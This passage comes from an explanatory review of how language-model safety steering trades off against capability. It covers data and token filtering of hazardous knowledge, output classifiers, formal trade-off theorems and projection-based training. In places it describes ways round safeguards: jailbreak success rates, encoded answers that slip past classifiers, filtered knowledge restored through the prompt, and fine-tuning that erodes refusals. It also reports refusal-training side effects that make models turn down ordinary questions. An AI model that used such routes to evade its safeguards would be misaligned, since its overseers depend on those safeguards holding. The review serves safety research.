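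With more than 10% toxic data, the steered models became more toxic again, though they remained less toxic than the steered clean model. Toxicity after preference training followed a similar curve, with ToxiGen scores of 38.9 with no 4chan data, 27.5 with 10%, 26.9 with 15% and 29.3 with 20%. After supervised fine-tuning, the amount of 4chan data made little difference, with scores between 37.5 and 39.3. Li and colleagues expect the best share to vary with model and dataset size, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

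They also attacked the models with automatically generated jailbreaks. Under strong steering, the attacks succeeded on 46% of 200 harmful requests against the clean model and 38.5% against the 4chan model, a difference of 15 requests that could be due to chance. Without steering, the attacks succeeded at least 80% of the time against both models.

### Removing knowledge of dangerous biology

A model can learn toxicity, which is a manner of speaking, from almost any kind of text, but detailed knowledge of how to alter a virus comes from far fewer documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering could remove such knowledge without wider damage to the model. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without filtering.

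The strictest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list of technical terms, which amounted to 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. A less strict version, used only in the final stage of training, sent such documents to a classifier and removed only those classified as dangerous. The filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents more than once, so that they received as many training tokens as the unfiltered model.

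To measure the intended loss, O'Brien and colleagues used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions on biology that could help someone make a weapon. Always picking the longest answer gets 46% of these questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did no better than chance on a harder version, in which they scored each answer separately without seeing the alternatives.

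O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability in unrelated areas. They tested the non-biology parts of MMLU, two tests of common sense, and LAMBADA. Welbl and colleagues' strictest toxicity filter had lowered the LAMBADA score by about 15 points, but it had also removed 78% of the documents, so the difference in results partly reflects how much text each filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues also acknowledge that removing over 8% of documents could affect behavior in ways that standard benchmarks don't measure.

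The missing knowledge was hard to put back. Even when the researchers fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about dangerous biology, the models resisted acquiring that knowledge much better than models protected by methods applied after pretraining. One such method, circuit breaking, trains a model to scramble its internal processing of dangerous text. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

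O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 10,000 training steps can probably run more. They think good training text may be scarcer than compute, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

The protection from filtering failed when the prompt supplied the information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but nothing the researchers tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

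A model with a search tool routinely works from supplied text, so a developer who tests a filtered model only on what it remembers could greatly overestimate its safety as an agent. The ability to use supplied text can also be useful if the developer controls access, because a company could connect a filtered model to a restricted database only for trusted users.

### Filtering single tokens

Removing a whole document because of one dangerous passage also removes the harmless text around it. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed only the passages. They used models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, which were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology.

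A classifier used the text on both sides of each token to label it as medical or not, since "virus" can refer to a disease or a computer program. In one version, the researchers left the medical tokens in the training text but did not train the model to predict them. In the other, they also replaced those tokens with a placeholder.

With the placeholder, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. The filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology, which is closely related to medicine, and had no noticeable effect on other subjects.

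The intended loss of knowledge was not always obvious from a filtered model's answers. When asked about dry lips, one model wrote fluently that they can be a symptom of cancer or heart disease, while others produced nonsense or repeated themselves. A filtered model that has not learned to decline such questions may give a confident wrong answer, which puts users at risk if they do not know what the developer removed.

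Rathi and Radford trained the models to refuse medical questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained without medical tokens refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no notable rise in refusals of ordinary questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones, so document filtering had made the later refusal training less precise.

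Token filtering also resisted fine-tuning better. Bringing the largest model back to the unfiltered model's level on medical text took 13 times as much fine-tuning data after token removal as after a leading unlearning method, but only 1.5 times as much after document filtering. The researchers did not test whether the models could use medical information in a prompt, and they cite O'Brien and colleagues' result as a reason not to rely on filtering alone.

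Filtering depends on accurate labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but in their experiments this also made the models worse at everything else.

### Why toxicity and technical knowledge differ

These results seem to conflict. Longpre and colleagues found that filtering toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity, and Li and colleagues found that it made models harder to steer away from toxicity. Yet Rathi and Radford's token-filtered model became easier to control on the subject filtered out of its training data.

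O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering affects propensities and knowledge differently. A model needs no special facts to be insulting or to try to comply with a harmful request, so removing examples of such behavior doesn't remove the ability, though it may leave the model with a poorer concept of what to avoid. But a laboratory procedure consists of precise facts, which a model cannot easily work out if it has never seen them. They offer this explanation as speculation, and their experiments covered only one kind of knowledge.

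Rathi and Radford give a more specific explanation for refusals, which is that a model never trained on medical words can refuse whenever the input looks unfamiliar. This doesn't work for toxic text, which mostly uses words that also occur in harmless text. In support of this, they found that filtered models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as the unfiltered model, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer who wanted the model to refuse questions about one but not the other would therefore have lost some control.

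### A partial filter on a leading open model

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot applied data filtering to a far larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about 3 trillion parameters. Moonshot planned from the start to publish the model's weights. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026), the company removed data related to cyberattacks from both the training text and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general coding skills.

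Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results of Moonshot's own test of how well models exploit real software flaws. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3% of the tasks. The released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81%, and a version trained without filtering solved 90.5%. Filtering therefore prevented only about a sixth of the 57-point increase over Kimi K3 that the unfiltered version achieved.

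This effect is much weaker than in the biology experiments, probably for two reasons. First, K3.1 Pro is K3 with much more training, so filtering the new data could not remove what K3 had already learned. Second, finding and exploiting a flaw depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. When a dangerous ability consists mostly of useful skills, a filter that keeps those skills will also leave much of the dangerous ability intact.

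The side effects of filtering are harder to judge. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. It still codes well, but only the unfiltered version's score would show whether filtering lowered its performance.

### Blocking finished answers

Anyone who runs a published model can leave out its output filter, so these filters mainly protect models that companies keep on their own servers. There, a classifier checks each answer, and sometimes the request or the model's activations, and blocks what it flags as dangerous.

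An output filter does not change the model, but users depend on the whole system, and the filter has its own steering distribution. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly in English and 60% in Korean. A filter built mainly on English text wrongly blocks 1% of harmless answers in English and 10% in Korean. If it blocks right and wrong answers equally often, users receive correct answers to 79.2% of questions in English and 54% in Korean, so the gap grows from 20 points to 25.2.

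Some systems generate a new answer when the filter blocks one. In that case,

probability that the system returns *y* ∝ p(*y*) × a(*y*)

where p(*y*) is the model's probability of answer *y* and a(*y*) is the chance that the filter lets it through. If 10% of a model's stories have gay characters, and the filter passes half of those stories but 99% of the others, only about 5.3% of the stories that reach users will have gay characters. Users see no refusals, so they have little reason to suspect a filter. The example is invented, but the type of error is real, as LlamaGuard 3's high rate of flagging reclaimed slurs shows.

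Filters can block very few harmless requests on average. In early 2026, Anthropic reported that its Constitutional Classifiers++, which screen conversations for help with weapons and similar dangers, refused 0.05% of production traffic. Nearly all production traffic is presumably harmless, so the system cannot be blocking a much larger share of harmless requests. An earlier version had raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points.

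The rate of false blocks can be low on average but high on one topic. At an average rate of 0.05%, 5 in 10,000 conversations are wrongly blocked. If 10 of those 10,000 conversations are about virology and all 5 blocks fall on them, half of the virology conversations are blocked. To find such a problem, a developer has to measure false blocks separately for each topic and language.

Long tasks also raise the risk of a false block, because an agent may call a model 200 times to finish one job. If each call had an independent 0.05% chance of a false block, about 10% of jobs would have at least one. At 0.5% per call, 63% would. In practice, blocks would cluster in jobs on sensitive subjects, so fewer jobs would be affected, but those jobs would fail more often. A filter that few people notice in chat could therefore make an agent unreliable for security or medical work.

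Filters also miss some of what they are meant to block. A user might, for example, ask for the answer in a code that the model can write but the classifier cannot decode. The filter has then failed to transfer to a new case, but the system is still no less safe than the model alone. It becomes less safe only if the developer relies on the filter and trains the model to refuse less, because a request that gets past the filter then reaches a model that is less likely to refuse it. Rathi and Radford note that attackers have found jailbreaks that take little effort even against systems with such classifiers.

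## Is the trade-off mathematically unavoidable?

Every kind of steering described so far has caused losses outside its target in at least some experiments. Experiments cannot prove that such losses are unavoidable, because a better method might prevent them. A simple argument shows that a trade-off is not logically necessary. The theorems that seem to imply otherwise assume a particular way of steering, such as adding the same vector on every input.

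### A rule with exceptions

Let O(x) be the original model's answer probabilities for an input x, and let T(x) be the probabilities a developer would prefer on some set of inputs H. Now define a steered model S:

S(x) = T(x) if x is in H, and O(x) otherwise

This function exists for any O, T and H. Its KL divergence from the original is zero outside H, so it keeps all of the original's abilities and safeguards there. For a short list of inputs, a developer could build it by writing a program that checks each request against the list before calling the model.

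If a real steered model does worse than S, something must have kept the developer from reaching S. She may not know exactly which inputs belong to H, because she has 300 example requests rather than a definition that covers every language and every way of disguising a request. The model may lack the capacity to represent both behaviors and the boundary between them. Or it may use the same internal features inside and outside H, so that changing them for one kind of input changes them for the other.

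The list of 300 requests has no side effects, but it fails as soon as someone rewords a request. A useful method has to generalize from its examples to similar inputs, and it can generalize too far.

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, give a formal version of this argument. They consider a developer who fine-tunes a model on a task, such as coding, and adds a penalty of weight λ for doing badly on a set of safety examples. They prove that the penalty raises the model's loss on the task, compared with the lowest possible loss, by at most

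λ × Σ D(x) × KL(safety answers to x ‖ task answers to x)

The sum covers only prompts that occur in both the safety data and the task data, and D(x) is the prompt's share of the safety data. Suppose the only shared prompt makes up 5% of the safety data, and its answers in the two datasets diverge by 3 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms. With λ = 2, the task loss rises by at most 0.3. If the datasets share no prompts, the task loss does not rise.

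The proof compares the trained model with a combined rule that gives task answers to task prompts and safety answers to all others. The trained model must do at least as well as this rule if it can represent the rule and training finds the best solution. The paper assumes that the model can represent each set of answers separately, which does not guarantee that it can represent the combined rule.

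In an experiment with Llama 2 7B, Chen and colleagues used a collection of general instructions as a stand-in for safety data. Task loss was smallest for code editing, which has little in common with those instructions, and larger for another set of general instructions. This fits the theorem only loosely, because the theorem counts prompts that occur in both datasets, whereas the researchers judged overlap by subject. If prompts that are merely similar also cause losses, the likely cause is generalization or shared features, which the bound leaves out.

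The researchers also tried keeping the weights close to their starting values instead of using the safety penalty. This protected the earlier training but limited learning of the new task more than the penalty did. A model whose weights can change only a little can represent fewer rules, so the rule the developer wants is less likely to be among them.

### Why small pushes are cheap

A fixed steering vector generally cannot reproduce S because it changes the activations on every input. In *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) worked out how much this should reduce helpfulness. They measure alignment as the probability of desired answers minus the probability of undesired ones, a score from −1 to 1. Helpfulness is the probability of the correct answer to an unrelated question.

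Their results rest on three assumptions:

- The change in the model's final layer is proportional to the steering strength *r*, as long as *r* is small.
- The steered behavior is linearly separable, meaning that the change raises the logit of every desired answer relative to every undesired one by at least a fixed margin.
- On unrelated questions, the change raises and lowers the logits of the most likely answers at random.

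The first two assumptions give a guarantee for alignment:

alignment score ≥ tanh(k·r + artanh(s₀))

Here s₀ is the score without steering, and *k* combines the margin with how strongly the vector moves the final layer. Tanh is nearly a straight line around zero and levels off at 1. With s₀ = 0 and k = 0.5, a strength of 0.2 guarantees a score of about 0.10, 0.4 guarantees about 0.20, and 4 guarantees about 0.96.

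Helpfulness changes more slowly at first because random effects partly cancel. Suppose a model gives the correct answer a probability of 80% and two wrong answers 10% each. Steering raises one wrong answer's logit by *x* relative to the correct answer's and lowers the other's by *x*. The probability of the correct answer becomes

0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1eˣ + 0.1e⁻ˣ)

For small *x*, one wrong answer gains almost exactly what the other loses. But eˣ rises slightly more than e⁻ˣ falls, so the two wrong answers together gain slightly, by an amount that grows with *x*². The table compares the correct answer's resulting loss with the gain on a target behavior. For that behavior, the desired and undesired answers start out equally likely, and steering raises the desired answer's logit by *x* relative to the other's.

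| Change in logit *x* | Gain in desired answer (points) | Loss in correct answer (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.08 |
| 0.2 | 5.0 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 23.1 | 7.8 |
| 2 | 38.1 | 28.5 |

Increasing *x* from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the gain and quadruples the loss, but the loss is still tiny. By *x* = 2, further steering adds more loss than gain.

Leaving out a small correction for rare tokens, the theorem on helpfulness is

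P(correct) ≤ P₀ / (P₀ + (1 − P₀) × a × (1 + b²r²/2))

P₀ is the probability of the correct answer without steering, while *a* (between 0 and 1) and *b* depend on the question.

Wolf and colleagues tested both predictions on Llama 2 13B. They steered the base model toward harmless and non-racist answers, and the chat version toward harmful and racist ones. Alignment followed the predicted tanh curve. Accuracy on three MMLU subjects peaked near zero steering strength and fell roughly as a parabola. A strength of 2.5 was enough to change the sign of every alignment score, and it reduced accuracy fairly little. They also checked the assumption of randomness on the ten most likely tokens for each question, and the changes in the logits roughly followed a bell curve.

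The theorem is weaker than the experiments, however, because it gives only a ceiling on helpfulness, and that ceiling starts above the model's actual performance. With P₀ = 0.6, a = 0.25 and b = 0.4, which are in line with the paper's estimates, the ceiling is 0.86 at zero strength and does not fall to 0.6 until the strength reaches about 6. At lower strengths, the theorem does not rule out that steering helps.

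It also leaves out questions where steering makes the correct answer gain on every other option or lose to every other option. With four options and random changes, the correct answer gains on all three others in a quarter of cases and loses to all three in another quarter. Wolf and colleagues handle these cases separately and show that average accuracy falls toward the level of random guessing as steering gets very strong.

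The result depends most on the assumption that steering affects other behaviors at random. If a vector regularly favors wrong answers on some kind of question, the effects do not cancel, and the loss grows in proportion to the steering strength even when that strength is low, whereas a vector that regularly favors right answers helps. The systematic side effects that Ong and colleagues measured suggest that many behaviors do not respond at random. Wolf and colleagues' result does not carry over directly to fine-tuning, which they expect to have an advantage because it does not necessarily add random noise to other behaviors.

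### Must any change raise the loss?

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, reached a quadratic law by another route. In a simplified language model, they prove that weak steering of strength α raises the average loss by about

½ × V × α²

where V is the variance of the vector's effects on the logits of possible next tokens, averaged over contexts. If a vector raises every logit by the same amount, V is zero and the predictions do not change. If it raises the logits of half the probability mass by 1 and lowers the rest by 1, V is 1, and a strength of 0.1 adds 0.005 to the loss.

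They conclude that "steering necessarily degrades global performance", which follows almost directly from their assumptions. They assume that the model has learned the exact frequencies of its training text, and they measure its loss on that same text. The model's predictions already have the lowest possible loss there, so any change to them must raise it.

Performance here includes predicting insults, and a detoxified model should get worse at that. The proof also does not apply to tasks the model did not already do perfectly, where a small change can help or hurt. It is therefore consistent with Yang and colleagues' finding that some weak steering slightly improved scores on unrelated tasks.

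The prediction held up well when Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured loss on a million tokens of web text in eleven models. In every model, loss rose in a U-shape as steering strength moved away from zero in either direction. It leveled off at very high strengths because the vector overwhelmed the prompt. At a strength of 200 toward "joy", for example, the most likely next words included "happiness" and "laughter".

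### The geometry of the alignment tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) calculates how much safety a developer can gain without changing any capability. The theory covers any method that changes activations, including fine-tuning. It treats safety and each capability as directions in activation space. Let *v* be the safety direction and *c* a capability direction, both of length 1, with an angle φ between them. A change δ in the activations changes safety by ΔS = v · δ and the capability by ΔC = c · δ. The length of δ is at most B, which represents the limit a KL penalty places on training.

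The best achievable safety gain for a given change in capability is then

ΔS = ΔC cos φ + sin φ √(B² − ΔC²)

This follows from splitting δ into a part along *c*, of length ΔC, and a perpendicular part, of length at most √(B² − ΔC²) by Pythagoras. The safety direction has components cos φ and sin φ along these two parts. The best values of ΔS and ΔC form part of an ellipse when plotted against each other, and Young calls this curve the frontier.

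With several capabilities, their directions span a subspace, the set of all directions one can make by combining them. Young defines the tax rate τ (tau) as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto this subspace. For a single capability, it is cos²φ. The part of *v* outside the subspace has length √(1 − τ), so the largest safety gain that leaves every capability unchanged is

tax-free safety = B√(1 − τ)

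This is 98% of the budget when τ is 0.04, 71% when τ is 0.5, and 32% when τ is 0.9.

A moderate overlap therefore causes little loss if the developer chooses the steering direction well. Suppose *v* and *c* have a cosine of −0.2, so τ is 0.04. Pushing straight along *v* gives the largest safety gain the budget allows but lowers the capability by 0.2B. Tilting the push until it is perpendicular to *c* reduces the safety gain by only 2% and, to a first approximation, leaves the capability unchanged.

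### High overlap can also be good news

At φ = 0, where τ is 1, the frontier equation reduces to ΔS = ΔC, so safety and capability rise together, although Young describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. The confusion arises because τ is the square of a cosine, so it doesn't show the cosine's sign. Cosines of 0.7 and −0.7 both give τ = 0.49, but if the developer pushes straight along *v*, capability rises by 0.7B when the cosine is positive and falls by 0.7B when it is negative.

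Young allows for a "negative tax", in which improving a capability also improves safety. But the paper defines τ = 1 as the case in which any safety gain requires a loss of capability. This does not follow from the equations, in which τ measures how much safety is available if every capability must stay exactly as it is. A developer would have no reason to require that if the capabilities were improving.

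The equations make a loss unavoidable only under a stricter condition. With one capability, the safety direction v must be exactly opposite to the capability direction (a cosine of −1). At any other angle, some change improves safety without lowering the capability, although the gain may be small for the budget. With several capabilities, Farkas's lemma shows that every safety gain lowers at least one of them only if −v is a weighted sum of the capability directions with no negative weights. For example, let the capability directions c₁ and c₂ be perpendicular and let v = (c₁ − c₂)/√2. Then τ is 1, but a change along c₁ improves both safety and the first capability and leaves the second unchanged.

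### What happens as models get wider?

Young also derives a scaling law for τ. Some capabilities overlap with safety because of what the tasks require, and this overlap stays the same in a larger model. Others overlap only because of superposition, the crowding of many features into limited dimensions. Two random directions in *d* dimensions have an average squared cosine of 1/*d*, so with *m′* such incidental capabilities,

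τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

where τ₀ is the irreducible part. With 100 incidental capabilities, the second term is 0.024 in a model with activations 4,096 numbers wide, and 0.006 at a width of 16,384. If τ₀ is zero, tax-free safety rises from 98.8% of the budget to 99.7%.

The incidental part is almost negligible in either model. If the theory is right, the large taxes measured in fine-tuned models must come from irreducible overlap, from training that uses its budget badly, or from effects outside the theory. The incidental part would stop shrinking if the number of relevant capabilities grew as fast as the width.

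Young's example of irreducible overlap is persuasive writing, which draws on the same understanding of readers as manipulation. This makes it hard to remove one skill and keep the other, but a model could still keep the skill and refuse to use it for manipulation, as the rule with exceptions would do. Young proposes using models of different sizes to measure how much real overlap is irreducible, but reports no measurements, so that question remains open. Young presents the theory's fit with earlier experiments as an illustration, not evidence.

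### Angles are hard to read

Measuring τ in a real model is difficult, partly because some directions are more sensitive than others. In the simple version of the theory, a change of a given length uses the same amount of the budget in every direction. Suppose v = (1, 0) and c = (0.6, 0.8), which gives τ = 0.36. If moving along the second axis uses up the budget twice as fast as moving along the first, the effective τ is 0.69. If moving along the first axis uses it up twice as fast instead, the effective τ is 0.12. Young's equations can account for these differences, but only if we know how much of the budget a change in each direction uses.

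*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* estimates them from a model's activations on ordinary text. It defines the damage from moving the activations from *h* to *x* as

(x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where the matrix Σ records which directions the model uses most and which it uses together. The method then searches for the least damaging change that produces a chosen amount of steering. Its accuracy was up to 20% higher than that of plain vector addition at the same rate of steering success, so some of the loss from plain addition was avoidable. Like τ, this measure counts improvements as damage, because it squares every change.

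A small cosine can also be misleading. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) compared training gradients with the direction in weight space from a safety-trained model back to its pretrained version. The cosines were only about 0.006, even where the two were significantly related. Random directions in a billion dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.00003, so 0.006 is nearly 200 times what chance would produce. Yet squaring it would give a τ of 0.00004, which looks like no tax. Activations have far fewer dimensions than weights, but Ong and colleagues found that a low cosine is weak evidence of independence there too.

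### Neither theory covers a change of inputs

Wolf and colleagues prove their results for one question at a time, with constants that depend on the question. Constants measured on ordinary English questions therefore place no limit on what happens in Korean or inside a jailbreak.

Young's theory uses the average change over all inputs and, as Young notes, does not cover worst-case inputs. Suppose training moves a model's activations by 1 in the safe direction on 99.9% of inputs and by 5 in the unsafe direction on the other 0.1%. The average change is still 0.994 in the safe direction. If the 0.1% are jailbreaks, an attacker will use only those inputs.

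The KL penalties used in training have the same weakness. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually measure the penalty on answers the model generates. Training averages it over prompts:

average KL = Σ (share of prompt type) × (KL on that type)

If 0.1% of training prompts are of some rare type and the model moves by 1 nat on them, the average divergence rises by only 0.001 nats. But a shift of 1 nat can be a large change in behavior, such as a fall in the refusal rate from 90% to 31%. A prompt type that never appears in training adds nothing to the average however far the model moves on it, so the penalty limits changes there only to the extent that its effect on other prompts carries over.

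Because the divergence is an average, it can also stay small when a rare answer to a common prompt becomes much more likely. Suppose the original model gives a certain terrible answer once in a billion times and the trained model gives it once in a thousand. The answer is now a million times as likely, yet the divergence is only about 0.013 nats. A developer who samples a few hundred answers would probably never see the terrible one. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) notes that extreme probability ratios on rare samples also make estimates of the divergence unstable.

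*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that a KL penalty does not fix heavy-tailed reward errors, where the reward model makes rare but enormous mistakes. For example, if the reward model overrates a terrible answer by 10,000 points, giving that answer once in a thousand times raises the average reward by about 10 while barely increasing the KL penalty.

A developer can compute the KL penalty on the inputs she most wants to protect. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues compared seven ways to keep fine-tuning from causing unwanted behavior elsewhere. A KL penalty on a small set of alignment examples worked better than more sophisticated methods, although a trade-off between capability and alignment remained. But *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* found that mixing carefully selected general examples into the training data gave better overall results than a KL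 penalty toward a safe model. Both methods depend on the developer knowing which inputs to include.

### What a proof would have to show

A proof that the trade-off is unavoidable would have to show that any steered model a developer could produce from limited data, if it behaves as intended on new inputs, must do worse than the unsteered model on some other inputs. The proof could not cover every possible function, because the rule with exceptions is a counterexample, so it would have to show that real networks cannot represent such a rule or that training cannot find it. It would also have to cover methods that steer only when an input calls for it.

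It is much easier to prove that a developer cannot rule out a loss of robustness by testing, because models that agree on every input she tests can still differ on other inputs. But one of those models may have lost no robustness, so this does not prove that a loss must occur.

One limit does apply to every method. A chemistry student and a poisoner can send the same question, word for word, and no rule that sees only the text can treat them differently. Let D be the total variation distance between harmful and harmless requests, which is 0 if the two kinds are distributed identically and 1 if they never overlap. For any rule,

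share of harmful requests answered + share of harmless requests refused ≥ 1 − D

If D is 0.9, a model that answers only 2% of harmful requests must refuse at least 8% of harmless ones. Disguised requests make the trade-off worse in practice, because a model may fail to distinguish texts that do differ. Knowing more about the user or the purpose of a request can raise D. The limit also applies to unsteered models, and it covers only requests that a model must either answer or refuse. It therefore gives no reason to expect that teaching a model to refuse will make it worse at algebra or easier to jailbreak.

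## Can better methods steer without the loss?

No theorem rules out steering without loss, so better methods might achieve it. On-policy training and rewriting safety data in the model's own words already reduce forgetting by keeping training close to what the model would write. Other methods address different causes of loss: training updates that disturb other abilities, steering that acts on every input even when unnecessary, and control that developers add only after pretraining. Several of these methods keep scores on standard benchmarks almost unchanged, but researchers have tested abilities and safeguards on unfamiliar inputs far less often.

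### Training in unused directions

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its incoming activations by weights. Suppose a layer computes w₁k₁ + w₂k₂, and k₂ is zero whenever the model processes mathematics or code but not when it processes harmful requests. Safety training can then change w₂ by any amount without changing the layer's output on mathematics or code. The directions along which a set of activations is always zero, such as k₂ here, form the set's null space.

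*Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The researchers ran the original model on 1,000 examples of common-sense questions, mathematics and code, and recorded the activations entering each layer. During safety training, they removed the part of each update that would act on directions these activations used. Because activations use almost every direction slightly, the researchers counted a direction as unused if its use fell below a set threshold.

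The table shows results in percent for Llama 3 8B. The middle column is ordinary preference training on safety labels.

| Test | Before | Preference training | Null-space method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, HarmBench | 7.5 | 5.7 | 0.2 |
| Harmful answers, SORRY-Bench | 34.2 | 14.8 | 16.8 |
| General knowledge, MMLU | 63.8 | 57.8 | 63.6 |
| Mathematics, GSM8K | 75.4 | 62.6 | 76.4 |
| Following instructions, AlpacaEval | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.2 |
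| Programming, LiveCodeBench | 13.4 | 10.7 | 13.4 |

On Qwen2.5 7B, none of the seven ability scores fell by more than 0.04 points. A second experiment is a fairer test, because the two kinds of training in the table differ in more than the projection. The same reinforcement learning without any constraint made the models safe but much less able. Adding a KL penalty preserved their abilities but considerably weakened the safety gains, while the projection preserved most of their abilities and most of the safety gains.

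The projection leaves part of the trade-off in place. When Niu and colleagues increased the protected sample from 500 to 2,000 examples, abilities held up better but safety declined, because fewer unused directions remained for safety training.

These are mostly standard benchmarks, and one of them, GSM8K, also supplied the protected mathematics examples. MMLU was not in the protected sample and hardly changed, so the protection extends somewhat beyond the sampled data. Two of the safety tests used questions written to provoke harmful answers, which is some evidence that the refusals carried over. But the study did not test abilities in other languages or dialects, where an input might use directions that the 1,000 examples did not.

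### Removing conflicts between gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, protect abilities using gradients instead of activations. Training moves the weights opposite to the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The researchers computed gradients on a few hundred examples of helpful and truthful answers. They then removed those directions from each safety update. With one ability direction *u* of length 1, the safety gradient *g* becomes

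g − (g · u)u

If *g* is (−3, 1) and *u* is (1, 0), the safety update would raise the ability loss, and the formula reduces *g* to the harmless (0, 1). If *g* is (3, 1), the update would lower both losses, but the formula still removes the component that would lower both. *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) keeps that component by projecting only when the two gradients conflict.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that two-stage safety training improved Qwen2.5 7B's scores by an average of 42.74% with projection, compared with 33.98% without it. These figures average the percentage changes on ten benchmarks, so a benchmark with a very low starting score can dominate them. About 86% of the difference comes from SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions on which the original model scored only 3.33%. Safety training lowered that score to 0.53% without projection and to 3.03% with it.

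Ordinary training reduced Qwen's score for following instructions from 64.3% to 51.9%, while training with projection left it at 64.0%. On MMLU, however, the model scored lower with projection (70.6%) than without it (72.1%).

One of the ten benchmarks, AdvGLUE, does test shifted inputs. It contains language-understanding questions that its creators altered to mislead models.

| Model | Before | Two-stage safety training | With projection |
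|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.3 | 34.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |

Projection prevented about three quarters of the loss on Llama and half of it on Qwen. When Qwen went through only one of the two training stages, projection barely changed this score. None of the other benchmarks contains the same questions unaltered, so some of the loss may be a general decline in understanding. Still, this is one of the few direct signs that a better training method can preserve an ability on difficult inputs. Projection also did not make Qwen easier to attack. An automated jailbreak succeeded 26% of the time after supervised safety training with projection and 32% without it.

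### Does the protection last?

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, argue that keeping updates perpendicular to sensitive directions gives false reassurance. They studied the reverse problem, in which later fine-tuning on a harmless subject erodes safety. In their theory, this happens under three conditions: safety depends heavily on a few directions in weight space, the new training initially moves the weights almost perpendicular to those directions, and the curvature of the training loss then bends the path toward them.

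A small example shows how this can happen. Let *x* be a harmless direction and *y* a sensitive one, both starting at zero, and let the new training minimize the loss −x − xy. Gradient descent then moves *x* at a rate of 1 + y and *y* at a rate of *x*. At first *y* does not move, but after a short time *t*, *x* is about *t* and *y* is about t²/2. If the damage to safety is y², it is about t⁴/4, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that under their conditions the damage grows at least this fast early in training.

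However, the proof describes training without a projection. If a method removed the *y* part of every update, *y* would stay at zero, and the third condition would fail. The objection to projection therefore depends on the sensitive directions changing as the model changes. Springer and colleagues say a projection must track these changes to keep working, but they do not test a projection method.

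Their experiments support only part of the theory. Fine-tuning all the weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 100 mathematics problems raised its harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5. The overlap between the weight changes and the safety-sensitive directions distinguished most of the riskier datasets from the safer ones, but not when the researchers used LoRA. Measuring the curvature would have taken too much computation, so they did not check whether the damage followed the fourth-power law.

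The same mathematics can describe safety training that erodes an ability, because the definitions cover any skill, but it is less clear that the conditions hold. Springer and colleagues describe safeguards as unusually brittle and cite evidence that removing about 3% of a model's weights can destroy its safety while leaving its abilities intact. If an ability such as algebra depends less on a few directions, the same drift would damage it less.

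Sun, Zhang and colleagues found direct evidence that the gradients used to protect a model's abilities can become outdated during training. Qwen scored 3.35% on SimpleQA after preference training when they recomputed the ability gradients every five steps, but only 1.50% when they computed them once, about as low as without any projection. The fixed gradients gave a better MMLU score, however, at 74.9% against 72.8%, so the effect of recomputing differs between abilities.

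In *SAVeR²*, the projection uses new gradients at every step. The safety tax then has an upper limit:

tax ≤ (L/2) × Σ η² × ‖update direction‖²

Here η is the step size, and L limits how sharply the reasoning objective can curve. With 100 steps of 0.01, the sum of η² is 0.01. With 1,000 steps of 0.001, the total distance is similar, but the sum is only 0.001. Smaller steps therefore tighten the guarantee, provided the gradients are exact. In practice, developers estimate the gradients from small batches. The guarantee also covers only average performance on the kinds of reasoning prompts used in training.

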